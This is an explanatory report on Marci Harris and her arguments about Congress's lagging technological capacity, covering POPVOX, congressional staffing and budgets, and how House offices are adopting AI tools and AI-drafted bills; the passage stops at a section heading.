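# Marci Harris on Congress, technology and AI

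## From House staffer to POPVOX: career, teaching and publications

Marci Harris is an American lawyer and former congressional staffer. She runs POPVOX, a company that makes civic technology (software for dealings between people and their government), and heads POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures modernise. In testimony, essays and interviews, she argues that Congress is falling behind the technology it must govern. Since systems such as ChatGPT arrived, she has also argued that Congress should use AI to rebuild its capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, time, money and tools it needs to make laws and oversee the executive branch. Much of her argument draws on the roughly three years she worked in the House of Representatives.

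### Who does what in Congress

Each House member has a personal office split between Washington and the home district. Its staff advise the member on votes, answer constituents (the people who live in the district) and do casework, which means contacting a federal agency on behalf of someone with a problem such as a missing pension or visa. Committees employ separate staff who specialize in one area of policy. They prepare hearings, work out the details of bills and question the agencies that carry out the laws. The committee relevant to Harris's career is Ways and Means, which handles taxes, trade and much of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

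Both kinds of office rely on nonpartisan support. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) researches questions from members and committees. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending and programs, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost. Lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel draft members' policy ideas as statutory text. None of these bodies tells members how to vote. That advice comes largely from personal staff, who usually cover several subjects and also see the office's mail.

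### Jackson, law school and the House

Harris comes from Tennessee and earned her first degree, in international relations, at Franklin University in Lugano, Switzerland, according to New America's *Marci Harris*. She was working for a newspaper in Jackson, Tennessee, when the mayor asked her to run his re-election campaign. The night before the vote, a tornado hit the town. The mayor told her to "find out what people need and get it", and she became the town's tornado recovery coordinator. Stanford Law School's *Marci Harris* dates the storm to 2003, while Personal Democracy Forum's *Marci Harris* dates it to 2004. She told a podcast of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, that the job taught her that nobody can fall back on the way things have always worked after a disaster. She credits that experience with her habit, as a junior staffer, of listing everything in Congress that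 somebody ought to fix.

Harris then earned a law degree from the University of Memphis. In 2006 she moved to Washington for an advanced law degree (LL.M.) at American University, where she specialised in administrative law. That field covers how agencies turn statutes into rules and how the public comments on them, which relates directly to her later interest in what happens to a law after Congress passes it.

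Accounts of her House job differ. Ash Center's *Marci Harris*, a profile from the Harvard centre for democratic governance where she is now a fellow, says she was on the staff of the Ways and Means Committee. She said much the same in a podcast interview, Rewiring the American Edge's *AI in Policy with Marci Harris* (2025). Her most exact account is in *Improving Constituent Engagement through Technology* (Harris, 2019), her written testimony to the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, a temporary House committee set up in 2019 to recommend reforms. She wrote that she interned with the Ways and Means health subcommittee and eventually became counsel "in the chairman's personal office", covering tax, trade and health.

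The chairman was Pete Stark, a California Democrat. According to Personal Democracy Forum, while Harris was Stark's counsel, from 2007, she also managed questions of fraud control and transparency in Medicare for the subcommittee. This largely reconciles the two versions, since she seems to have held a personal-office post that included committee work. She saw both constituent mail and legislative detail in that job, and both appear in her later arguments.

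Several biographies credit her with helping to draft the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010. That needs a small qualification, because she worked on the House's side of the legislation. San Jose State University's *Marci Harris* places her on the House "Tri-Com" team, which drew on three committees to write the House's health reform bill. The act that President Obama signed in March 2010 was based on the Senate's bill, and Harris had left her job in Congress the month before.

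### What she saw, and the site she built

In law school, Harris had taken notes on a laptop and searched cases in online databases. The House still ran on paper, and she told the Select Committee that arriving there "was like stepping back in time". Meanwhile, the fight over health reform was bringing offices more messages from constituents and advocacy groups than they had received before.

Harris has often recalled that her boss wanted to know the same few things about any bill: which members had co-sponsored it, where the interest groups stood, and whether anyone in the district was writing in about it. With those answers, he usually knew his position before he had seen the text. Every staffer in the building was looking for the same information, but it was scattered across separate systems, she explained in CitizenLab's *What's changed isn't the technology, it's the government listening*,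 an interview for a series on digital democracy. The public had just as much trouble getting good information. Constituents "frequently were scared about things not actually happening", she said in Microsoft's *Building a New America* (2018).

Harris first assumed that Congress should build the remedy itself, and she looked for the office responsible for such work. She found that she could build a system for House Democrats or one for Senate Republicans, but no office managed digital infrastructure for both parties and both chambers, as the Architect of the Capitol does for the buildings. As far as she knew, that was still true in 2019.

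When she told the story on Rewiring the American Edge in 2025, she added that staff make decisions under a flood of advocacy and that their wording then shapes what the executive branch can deliver. Her example was the troubled rollout of healthcare.gov, the federal insurance website, in October 2013, more than three years after she had left the House. Her 2019 testimony traces POPVOX to paper systems and unmanageable mail and does not mention implementation. She seems to have become concerned with how laws work in practice later and then read that concern back into her time as a staffer, though this does not make the lesson wrong.

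She left in February 2010 to found POPVOX, short for *vox populi*, with Rachna Choudhry, who had spent ten years in advocacy and lobbying for nonprofits, and Joshua Tauberer, who had created the bill-tracking site GovTrack. The public site opened in January 2011, according to TEDxMidAtlantic. It worked like this:

- The site listed the bills before Congress, with the positions that organisations had taken on each.
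- A user opened an account with a real name, postal address and email, chose a bill, and wrote to their own lawmakers for or against it.
- Other visitors could read the message without learning who had sent it. The lawmaker's office received the name and address, and so could tell that the writer lived in the district.

POPVOX had no discussion threads, which Harris thinks spared it much of the trolling seen elsewhere. It won a start-up competition at the South by Southwest festival in 2011, and Harris pitched to venture capital firms in Silicon Valley but then decided against taking their money. She told the R Street Institute that investors would eventually have pressed for choices at odds with the company's civic purpose, and she gave CitizenLab two examples: selling user data and letting people pay to push a topic up the page. Philanthropic grants paid for some of the later projects instead.

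### Her verdict, and the turn to staff

The site worked as designed, delivering half a million messages in its early years and eventually millions, from every congressional district, but Harris does not consider that a success. On Rewiring the American Edge in 2025, she recalled that she and her co-founders had expected to "solve all the problems of Congress with a website". She said the site fell short of its aim of helping people understand what Congress was doing. Many of its heaviest users were "frequent flyers" whose advocacy "was not super productive".

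This is a founder's judgement of her own product, with no outside evaluation behind it, but founders seldom judge their own products too harshly. Figures in her 2019 testimony are consistent with her view. The House's electronic gateway for messages from outside advocacy services carried 8.8 million messages in 2016 and 28 million in 2017. Some of that increase may reflect more services using the gateway, which began only in 2015. Even so, Congress's problem was plainly not a shortage of incoming messages.

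Around 2017 the company shifted to working directly with committees and their staffs. One product, LegiDash, built with a grant from the Democracy Fund, a foundation, gave House staff a calendar, a directory and a bill tracker. It also let lawmakers post updates that anyone could read but only constituents could answer. In another project, the House Natural Resources Committee invited public comment on a draft bill. Fewer people took part than in a mass letter campaign, but by Harris's account the input was better and more of it made it into the legislative process. She told CitizenLab that "technology isn't the key" for most of what POPVOX worked on, and that the change was in members of Congress, who were now willing to listen.

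In 2021 the team set up POPVOX Foundation as a separate charity. POPVOX now describes this as the point when it recognised that "the deeper problem was not engagement; it was capacity". The Foundation does research, trains staff and advises legislatures, and at first it worked mainly with Congress. In March 2022 the Hewlett Foundation gave it $300,000 over two years (Hewlett Foundation, *POPVOX Foundation*). In 2023 Harris began what Stanford Law School calls the first staff-level sessions for sharing information about AI in the legislative branch. In 2025 the Foundation launched the Digital Parliaments Project, which gives technical support to legislatures in the Global South (Committee on House Administration Democrats, *Aubrey Wilson Biography*). The Foundation's stated purpose is to help democratic institutions keep up with technology. Harris calls this difficulty the pacing problem,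 a term she borrows from the legal scholar Gary Marchant.

The company, POPVOX Inc., continued alongside the charity and has since relaunched as a maker of AI tools for legislatures, which organise records, find connections between them and draft starting points for staff. POPVOX describes the two bodies as "separate organizations" and the Foundation as independent, but Harris leads both. She therefore has a commercial interest in persuading legislatures to adopt AI, as well as long experience of the subject. Her argument still deserves consideration, but outside evidence is preferable where it exists, especially on how well such tools perform.

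### Teaching and fellowships

Harris taught public policy and government as a lecturer in political science at San Jose State University and as an adjunct professor in the University of San Francisco's School of Management. She also taught civic technology as a lecturer in the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley. The Ash Center now lists all three as former posts.

Harris was in the first group of Technology and Democracy Fellows at the Harvard Kennedy School's Ash Center in 2016, and she is a Policy Fellow there for the 2026–27 academic year. Between those fellowships, she held another with New America's California programme and was affiliated with a technology policy lab at Berkeley.

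### Publications and testimony

Congressional staff rarely speak in public about how their workplace could improve, because speaking is the boss's job. Harris gave that to the R Street Institute as one reason why she writes: former staff can say what current staff will not. Her main works outside journalism, with their authorship, are these:

- **2018, joint.** Recommendations to the government of Puerto Rico on recovery after a disaster, from a team that she led with the People-Centered Internet, a nonprofit.
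- **5 June 2019, her own.** *Improving Constituent Engagement through Technology*, testimony to the Select Committee with five recommendations on how Congress handles what it hears from the public. She testified to the committee on other occasions too.
- **2019, joint.** Recommendations on technology and innovation for the same committee, from a task force of the American Political Science Association. Harris was one of several co-writers, and the group was still at work when she testified in June.
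- **Announced for 2026, her own.** *Reconstitution*, a book on redesigning American government.

She also contributes to Tech Policy Press, an outlet that covers technology and democracy, and has written essays on how congressional offices should use AI.

Ideapress Publishing is the publisher of *Reconstitution*, a 320-page hardcover. Booksellers have advertised progressively later release dates. Target listed it for 19 May 2026, and Bulk Bookstore, whose listing draws on trade data from April, gave 30 June. The Nile, a New Zealand shop, gave 11 August, though shops far from the publisher often get a book later. All three were taking advance orders or announcing a date, so their listings don't show that anyone has received a copy.

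Descriptions from organizations affiliated with Harris suggest that the book was delayed. The Ash Center described it as forthcoming in August 2026, and POPVOX still did in late November. Either description could have been out of date, but the Ash Center profile covers a fellowship that began only this academic year. The profile also gives a new subtitle, *A Governing Blueprint for the AI Era*, while booksellers list *A Blueprint for American Governance in an Age of Acceleration*. The change may mean that the author or publisher was still revising the book. *Reconstitution* had probably not come out by the end of November 2026. Until it does, the public can learn about its argument mainly from the publisher's description, in which Harris compares the Constitution to source code that needs reworking for modern hardware.

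## Why Congress falls behind: the three pacing problems

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told Harris that he and his colleagues coined the term in the mid-2000s for the title of a National Science Foundation grant. Harris adopted the term in a 2019 essay. She first credited the Yale bioethicist Wendell Wallach, but corrected the text after he pointed out that he had learned of the idea from Marchant.

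To explain why the gap keeps growing, Harris turned to Adam Thierer, a technology policy scholar then at the free-market Mercatus Center. Thierer blames the accelerating rate of invention, the public's growing appetite for new technology, and political inertia, which he also calls "demosclerosis". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, traces that word to Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution, who used it to mean a government's progressive loss of the ability to adapt. Congress can't do much about how fast engineers invent things or people buy them, but it can reduce its own inertia, which Harris set out to explain.

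### Three gaps instead of one

In 2019 Harris worked with two political scientists, Claire Abernathy of Stockton University and Kevin Esterling of the University of California, Riverside. They belonged to an American Political Science Association task force preparing advice for the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress. The three began with Marchant's idea and soon decided that Congress was lagging in three ways. Harris wrote the essay alone, but she presents the distinction as the group's.

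The external pacing problem is that Congress can't keep up with industry and society. Harris's examples include encryption, cryptocurrency, driverless cars, regenerative medicine and AI. She thinks Congress has too few staff and advisers to anticipate such developments or understand them well, so laws about them are often out of date by the time they take effect.

The inter-branch problem is that Congress has fallen behind the agencies it oversees. From 2014 the executive branch recruited technologists for "tours of duty" as Presidential Innovation Fellows, in a digital services team called 18F and in the US Digital Service. Harris finds it ironic that Congress itself ordered and funded many of the executive's upgrades:

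- The DATA Act of 2014 gave federal contractors and grantees a single portal for reporting how they spend public money.
- The Modernizing Government Technology Act of 2017 created funds for agencies' IT projects.
- The 21st Century IDEA Act of 2018 told agencies to digitise forms and improve their websites.
- A law on evidence-based policymaking, signed in 2019, required agencies to publish non-sensitive data in machine-readable form.

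Congress meanwhile neglected its own technology, though the contrast with the executive branch is less sharp now. In July 2025 Harris told Rewiring the American Edge that the government had folded the digital teams into the DOGE service, the Trump administration's successor to the US Digital Service, and that many good people had left. The loss of technologists makes the executive branch easier to keep up with, but Congress is no better informed.

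The internal problem is that Congress doesn't use modern tools and working practices. When Harris wrote, staff entered records of constituents' calls by hand and circulated letters and co-sponsorship forms on paper. Security depended largely on Capitol Police officers recognising lawmakers' faces. Some of this has changed. On *Congress as First Branch, Once Again*, a FEDtalk podcast from about early 2024, she recalled that reforms she and others had sought for ten years, including digital submission of bills, arrived "over a weekend" in the pandemic. She rightly presented this as good news, but it also suggests that the paper system had lasted more because of a lack of urgency than because of any technical difficulty.

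### How the argument runs

Harris holds that the three problems are connected. Her argument, step by step, is roughly this:

1. Congress does much of its routine work by hand or on obsolete systems, which uses up staff time.
2. Staff time is limited, so those hours come out of the time available for learning about policy.
3. Members depend on staff to follow new technology, so the external gap grows.
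4. Agencies increasingly use real-time data and sophisticated algorithms. Staff who rely on annual reports and audits can't oversee them effectively, so the inter-branch gap grows too.
5. Congress therefore has to modernise its own operations if it wants to govern technology or check the executive.

The claim about oversight has some outside support. A reporter writing in Christianity Today (2026) had several times found agencies ignoring the plain meaning of a law to escape congressional oversight. The overburdened staff responsible for watching those agencies hadn't noticed until the reporter told them.

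Harris gives less evidence for the claim about lost time. She concedes that the internal problem is "rarely documented except through the war stories" of former interns and staff, and she doesn't estimate the hours lost. Saving time also doesn't automatically build expertise, because a staffer who no longer types up phone calls may spend that time answering more mail.

### Staff and money

The argument therefore depends on Congress's legislative capacity and on what management researchers call absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and apply useful outside information. Harris doesn't use the second term in her essay, but it fits her complaint, since an office can receive a great deal of information about AI and still have nobody who can tell which parts matter. The political scientists Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) make a similar point. They accept that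 polarisation has worsened gridlock, but they see the committee system's capacity to process information about policy problems and solutions as a broader concern.

The total number of House staff has hardly changed in half a century. It was 8,831 in 1977 and 9,247 in 2023, according to the CRS report *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023). But staff have shifted from committees to members' personal offices and the leadership. Committee staff fell from more than 2,000 in 1978 to 1,170 in 2023, according to a Roll Call article quoted by the Dreier Roundtable, a public affairs programme at Claremont McKenna College. Committee staff are Congress's specialists, so losing them probably hurts absorptive capacity more than one would expect from the headcount.

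The support agencies have not made up the difference. The Congressional Budget Office has roughly 270 staff, according to its *CBO Mission* (2026). Co-Equal, a group that campaigns for stronger congressional oversight, calculates that GAO, Congress's auditor, has lost over a third of its staff since 1994. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports over 23 years before Republicans under Newt Gingrich abolished it in the 1990s. The office's final budget was $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team to take over part of the office's work, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that this was "better than nothing"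 but not a full replacement.

Congress's funding for itself has held up better than its reformers usually suggest. In constant 2026 dollars, the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) shows it falling from $6.69 billion in 2010 to $5.49 billion in 2013, then recovering to $7.26 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 8 per cent higher than in 2010, though only around 0.4 per cent of the spending that Congress sets each year. However, the total also covers policing and the upkeep of buildings, so it can grow without giving Congress more expertise. The Capitol Police alone received about $880 million in 2026, more than GAO did.

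Demand for that expertise is also rising. Courts used to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, a doctrine called Chevron deference, until the Supreme Court ended it in 2024. Warren Burke, who heads the House Office of Legislative Counsel, told appropriators in 2025 that the ruling may be leading members to ask for more detailed bills. Roll Call's *Congressional agencies look for boost amid government downsizing* (2025) reported that he asked for roughly 25 per cent more money, partly because of the extra work.

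### The fight over GAO

In June 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget nearly in half. A subcommittee approved the bill 6–4 along party lines, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). Two days later Townsend (2025), director of the Carl Levin Center for Oversight and Democracy, and seven co-signatories, including Harris, wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee. The signatories came from the right as well as from watchdog groups. They objected to the $396.5 million cut and to a clause that would stop GAO from enforcing the 1974 law against a president withholding money Congress has appropriated. They also opposed a 10 per cent cut to the Library of Congress, which houses CRS, and warned of "continued erosion of congressional capacity".

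The deep cut did not become law. GAO received $811.9 million for fiscal 2026, about the same as before (Senate Appropriations Committee, *FY26 Legislative Branch Bill Summary*). In May 2026 the House committee tried again with a bill that would cut GAO's funding by $200 million. Democrats on the committee estimate that this would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *Legislative Branch*). In November Senate Republicans countered with a draft that would give GAO $860 million (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). The two chambers have not yet agreed on a figure, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

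The House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027* cuts GAO by a quarter but gives CRS $3.6 million more than the year before, so neglect is a poor explanation for this dispute and general thrift can't be the whole reason. Democrats call the 2025 cut retribution for GAO's finding that President Trump illegally withheld funds. The White House budget office answers that GAO has no authority over the administration. Whichever side is right, the majority was choosing to weaken one kind of capacity, and new software would not have changed that decision.

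### A test case: the AI bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) lays out its main terms and questions Trahan about them. The draft would put binding duties on companies that have trained one of the most advanced models and have annual revenue of at least $500 million. Independent organisations would audit these companies from inside. For three years, federal law would override (or "preempt") state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models, but states could still regulate how people deploy and use them.

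A staffer who advises a member on this draft has to make technical judgements, such as whether revenue is a sensible proxy for danger and where a model's development ends and its deployment begins, for instance when a companion chatbot harms children. Trahan herself says this line is "genuinely difficult" to draw in a statute. The staffer also needs to know whether anyone can yet measure the risks that auditors are supposed to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's published plan for regulation covered preemption in far more detail than measurement methods, thresholds or assessment bodies, and that policymakers would have to build much of that themselves.

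Congressional staff often start work on AI with very little guidance. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, told Transformer that people on Capitol Hill come to him saying that their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given no other direction. Much of what they then learn comes from briefings by AI companies. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent $6 million between them. Fellowship programmes place technologists in congressional offices, though some critics object to their links with the industry. Since spring 2026, POPVOX Foundation has also published a monthly newsletter, *Keeping Pace*, which promises staff AI education with "no vendor bias". This supports Harris's account of the external problem. Staff have plenty of information about AI but few independent people to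 help them judge it.

It is much less clear that lack of knowledge stops the laws from passing. Critics immediately attacked the Obernolte-Trahan draft over preemption. The consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected, while two technology trade associations supported the draft. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had studied AI with Obernolte when they jointly led the House's bipartisan AI task force, but he and the other co-chairs of a newer House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Privacy is a similar case. Trahan said Congress had talked for years about reining in data brokers, who trade in personal information, and had still not acted.

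MacCleery (2026) goes further in *America's AI Governance Crisis is a Democracy Crisis* and rejects outright the usual explanation that technology moves too fast and lawmakers lack expertise. This rejection seems too strong, because a Congress with more specialists would probably write better definitions and rely less on company briefings. Capacity seems to matter more for what an AI bill contains than for whether it passes.

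### Polarisation, incentives and the case for slow law

Other critics of Congress see politics as a bigger problem than tools. Belcher (2026) blames polarisation, media incentives and the centralisation of power in party leaders, and adds that roughly a third of today's lawmakers have never meaningfully participated in a formal conference, where the House and Senate reconcile their versions of a major bill. Daniel Schuman, then a colleague of Harris's at the Foundation, likewise said on the FEDtalk podcast that power had been collecting around the leadership for some thirty years, particularly in the House. If a few leaders settle the outcome, better-informed staff elsewhere may not change much. *Building Up Congress* (2025), by Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for smaller government, accepts that Congress may need more resources but argues that it could do a lot with those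 it has, starting by letting committees drive policy again.

Congress also has weak incentives to invest in its capacity. Kosar told Transformer that Congress could fund its support agencies at whatever level it liked but doesn't seem to want to. Voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, so few members will argue in public for more.

Harris's best answer to the claim that polarisation makes all reform impossible is the record of the modernisation effort. When she wrote her essay, every vote in the Select Committee had been unanimous, and on FEDtalk she argued that institutional repairs can go ahead because the headlines are about something else. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't extend from changes that benefit both parties, such as electronic signatures, to harder cases that don't, such as an auditor finding that the president has broken the law.

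Another objection is that slow lawmaking may do some good. Thierer, whose three causes Harris borrows, is a leading advocate of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should generally be free to try new technologies without first getting government permission. On this view, delay gives inventors room to experiment and keeps lawmakers from writing early guesses into law. Harris's own remark that technology laws are often out of date on arrival could be used to argue for waiting. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, raises a problem specific to AI that more congressional staff would not solve. In *AI Doesn't Need a Regulator, It Needs a Referee*, he points out that the laboratories themselves cannot predict or explain everything their models do, and he warns against expecting Congress to legislate the risks away.

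These objections apply more to hasty rules than to building Congress's capacity to understand technology. Congress can still decide to leave a technology alone once it understands it. Without that understanding, it does so by default and may not notice when the reasons for waiting no longer apply.

### What Harris has said about governing AI

Harris has made no known statement on how Congress should regulate AI companies or on how dangerous advanced AI might become. The closest is a warning at the end of her 2025 interview with Rewiring the American Edge that, unless democratic institutions start to catch up, "we're going to be lobbying tech companies to protect our rights". Voters can't remove a company's managers the way they can remove a member of Congress.

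Legislators are already debating rules that technology companies helped to frame. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Debatable* in April that technology executives have become fixtures on Capitol Hill, and their companies now also spend money on politics. Eight days after OpenAI published the plan that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised, Anthropic published its own framework, which includes a testing regime modelled on aviation safety.

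Harris's warning leaves out the states. Legislators in 48 of them introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, by Transformer's midyear count, so people who get nothing from Congress can turn to their states as well as the companies. How long they can do so depends partly on whether the federal government preempts state law. Trahan says overriding state law without a meaningful federal standard would amount to a moratorium on regulation. If that happened, Harris's prediction would be much closer to coming true.

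## What congressional staff should and should not use AI for

Harris wants AI to take over some of the office work that leaves congressional staff too little time for policy. She would let it assist them, but she doesn't want anyone to rely on its output as expert advice or as law. She first made this distinction in a February 2023 article with Daniel Schuman, then at the advocacy group Demand Progress, and Zach Graves, then head of the Lincoln Network, a technology policy group. By the time it appeared, about ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Representative Ted Lieu had introduced a bill drafted by an AI, and another Democrat had read an AI-written speech on the House floor.

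### The line in *Bots in Congress*

Schuman, Harris and Graves (2023), in *Bots in Congress*, recommended AI for work that offices do in bulk:

- Drafting routine text, such as press releases, speeches, op-eds, oversight letters, replies to constituents and questions for witnesses.
- Summarising incoming material, such as government documents, hearing transcripts, mass emails and messages from interest groups.
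- Searching legislative data, for instance to find likely co-sponsors or to judge whether a bill will move.

They adopted a Harvard paper's diagnosis that Congress suffers from "a failure of absorptive capacity", and thought AI could help staff pick out the information that matters. All of this work would need "disciplined human oversight".

They thought AI was less likely to be useful for drafting bills in the near term. Drafting takes specialised knowledge, attention to detail and a sense of context, which the language models of early 2023 lacked, and one word can change what a law does. If a law says the health secretary "shall" pay grants to rural pharmacies, the secretary has to pay them, whereas "may" lets the secretary decline. A chatbot might use either word, and a hurried staffer might not notice. They also warned offices against treating chatbots as policy experts, because a confident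 answer could be wrong.

The three considered a drafting tool that Congress would build itself. It could help with urgent amendments, for which offices otherwise have to wait for the Office of Legislative Counsel. But Congress has little experience building advanced software, the work would be expensive, and the tool might never be accurate enough. The cost argument has since weakened, because offices can now use much better general models without building anything.

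The article also proposed four steps for Congress:

1. Ask vendors, especially those that supply software for constituent mail, to add language models to their products.
2. Set up a working group in each chamber to write best practices.
3. Question AI experts, including people from the leading companies, in interviews and hearings.
4. Commission studies from the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Public Administration.

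*Representative Bodies in the AI Era* (Harris and Wilson, 2024) reports that both chambers had working groups and initial guidance on AI by the end of 2023. Aubrey Wilson, Harris's colleague at POPVOX Foundation, had earlier worked for the House committee that oversees the chamber's technology. Their guide recommends that legislatures adopt AI in phases and does not cover how to regulate it. Legislatures should first let staff experiment and share what they learn, then commission studies and prototypes, later connect AI to existing systems, and finally adopt custom models for oversight and for dealing with constituents.

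The guide also shows that AI, broadly defined, was not new to Congress. Since 2017 the House has invested in the Comparative Print Suite, which shows staff how a draft bill would change existing law. GAO built a simulator of identity checks for people applying for benefits. A user who set it to allow no fraud could see the benefits programme become harder to use. Such tools help people examine a choice, an idea Harris later applied to generative AI.

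### Policy Sandbox, step by step

In July 2025 Harris told Rewiring the American Edge about a prototype called Policy Sandbox, which helps a staffer think through a policy idea before anyone drafts a bill. At the time it used retrieval-augmented generation with an OpenAI model, though her team could switch to another company's model.

A language model working alone answers from patterns it learned in training, so its information may be out of date and its sources hard to trace. A retrieval-augmented system first searches a collection of documents. Developers typically split the documents into short passages and store each one with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software turns it into numbers too, finds the passages that match most closely, and sends them to the model with the question. The model bases its answer on those passages. This makes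 invented facts less likely and sources easier to check, but the search can miss an important report, and the model can still misread what it receives.

Policy Sandbox searches reports by CRS, GAO and CBO. If a House member wanted to stop small towns from losing their last pharmacy, the software might find a CRS report on rural health programmes, a GAO audit of an earlier grant scheme and a CBO cost estimate for a similar idea. It would then prompt the staffer for any statements the member had made on the subject. A past promise of tax relief for small businesses, for example, might suggest a tax credit.

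Next, the staffer would consider the member's committee. A tax credit would go to Ways and Means, while a grant programme run by the health department would probably go to Energy and Commerce. If the member sits on Energy and Commerce, he may have more influence over a grant. Finally, the software would prompt the staffer to consider how the policy should work in practice, which might mean deciding which towns qualify and whether a pharmacy can keep the money if it closes a year later.

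The result is a policy memo for the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers would write the bill. Harris said the tool leaves out legislative language "on purpose". She recalled that when her team asked the office about the idea, the lawyers said it would help because staffers sometimes don't know what they are asking for. She reported no trial of the tool, so its value in practice is unknown.

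The design has a good precedent, though. Ward Hussey, the House's principal tax drafter for much of the post-war period, used to question staff closely about their policy choices before he wrote any text. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* recounts this history and dates the end of the purely conceptual stage at Ways and Means to the mid-1990s. Policy Sandbox would bring back some of that questioning.

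### Who is responsible

Harris says members of Congress are responsible for whatever AI contributes to their work. Members already let interns draft talking points and staffers draft speeches, she told Rewiring the American Edge, and they usually read the text before they deliver it. With AI, too, she said, "you're going to be the one signing your name or voting for that bill". She also urged staff to compare several chatbots to learn each one's limits and biases.

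This is sound as a rule about blame, but as a safeguard it works better for speeches than for statutes. A member can hear when a speech is wrong, but nobody can check a long bill that way. The House-passed version of the annual defence bill for 2025 was 1,484 pages long, after 338 amendments, according to *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025). A member who votes on such a bill has to trust that somebody else checked the cross-references.

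### What Congress allows

The House announced its AI policy on 19 September 2024, according to Schuman's (2026) testimony to House appropriators. Both chambers have since approved Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for official work, and the House has also approved Claude. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and about half were in use by August 2026, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished.

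House guidance bars staff from giving a chatbot sensitive information about constituents, making deepfakes, or using AI to decide personnel matters or finalise legislation. Staff may therefore use AI to help write a bill as long as a person finishes it. *Bots in Congress* was stricter about drafting. It also recommended AI for casework letters, which the House limits by barring staff from entering the constituent's identity. Copilot refuses requests to criticise a party or politician, so staff cannot use it for some press releases.

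Some offices also worry about using AI for speeches and letters, which the article treated as routine. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, lets her staff use AI to streamline their work but not to produce final products such as floor speeches. Sydney Broome, a House press secretary, saves three or four hours a week by using Claude for tasks such as finding local reporters' contacts, but she won't use it for anything in her boss's name. Their concern is reasonable, since a speech or letter is supposed to tell people what their own representative thinks.

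Most staff who spoke to the Post didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had punished someone for breaking them. In June 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed a summary of an amendment to the defence bill with the words "Claude responded" in its first line. Luna said her staff had not used AI for the amendment itself. Even so, nobody seems to have read the opening of a short summary before it entered the public record, and Harris's principle depends on that kind of reading.

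### When the drafts reach the lawyers

On 17 August 2026 Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were sending AI-drafted bills to the Office of Legislative Counsel. The story relied on eight current and former officials who have worked with the office, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. Harris's one quoted remark, on the office's importance, was that when people talk about Congress's ability to legislate, "we are talking about this office".

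Other people made the alarming claims. An anonymous source who had advised the office on technology said its lawyers spend longer fixing AI drafts than they would writing the bills themselves. An unnamed House staffer called the situation "absolutely terrifying". Schuman, by then at the American Governance Institute, said AI can't draft legislation "that you would want to enact into law". He and Harris wrote something similar in 2023, but Harris didn't repeat it here.

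Politico also cited a 72 per cent rise in requests to the office, a figure that covers only the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025. Burke had reported it that April without attributing it to AI. His testimony of March 2026, as The Next Web reports it, gives a much smaller rise over 13 months. Subtracting one period from the other shows what happened in between:

| Period | Previous Congress | Current Congress | Change |
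|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months in total | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

After the early rush, members and staff made slightly fewer requests than they had two years before. The number of requests shows no flood of AI-drafted bills, but each request could still be taking longer, which these figures don't measure. Burke wrote in March that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" and that text from outside, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review. The extra work would fall on an office where 58 per cent of the attorneys have less than ten years' service and the experts must also train the newcomers.

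If AI drafted the pharmacy bill, the text could look professional and still contain errors. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, told Politico that AI has trouble deciding whether money should take the form of a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A draft might also define "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude pharmacies in Washington, DC, and on tribal land. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, was most worried about wrong citations to existing law.

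Hershowitz contrasted such drafts with the Comparative Print Suite, which returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. A chatbot will often write something plausible instead. This suggests that AI can work safely on statutory text when the tool reports its failures, which is a more useful test than whether the task counts as drafting.

Politico found no bill voted on in either chamber that was written entirely by AI. But in 2025 Burke's office made mistakes more likely to get through by opening a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and don't want legal review. The track is a sensible way to save lawyers' time, but an AI-drafted bill could reach the House that way without a lawyer there checking it.

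### The CRS summaries

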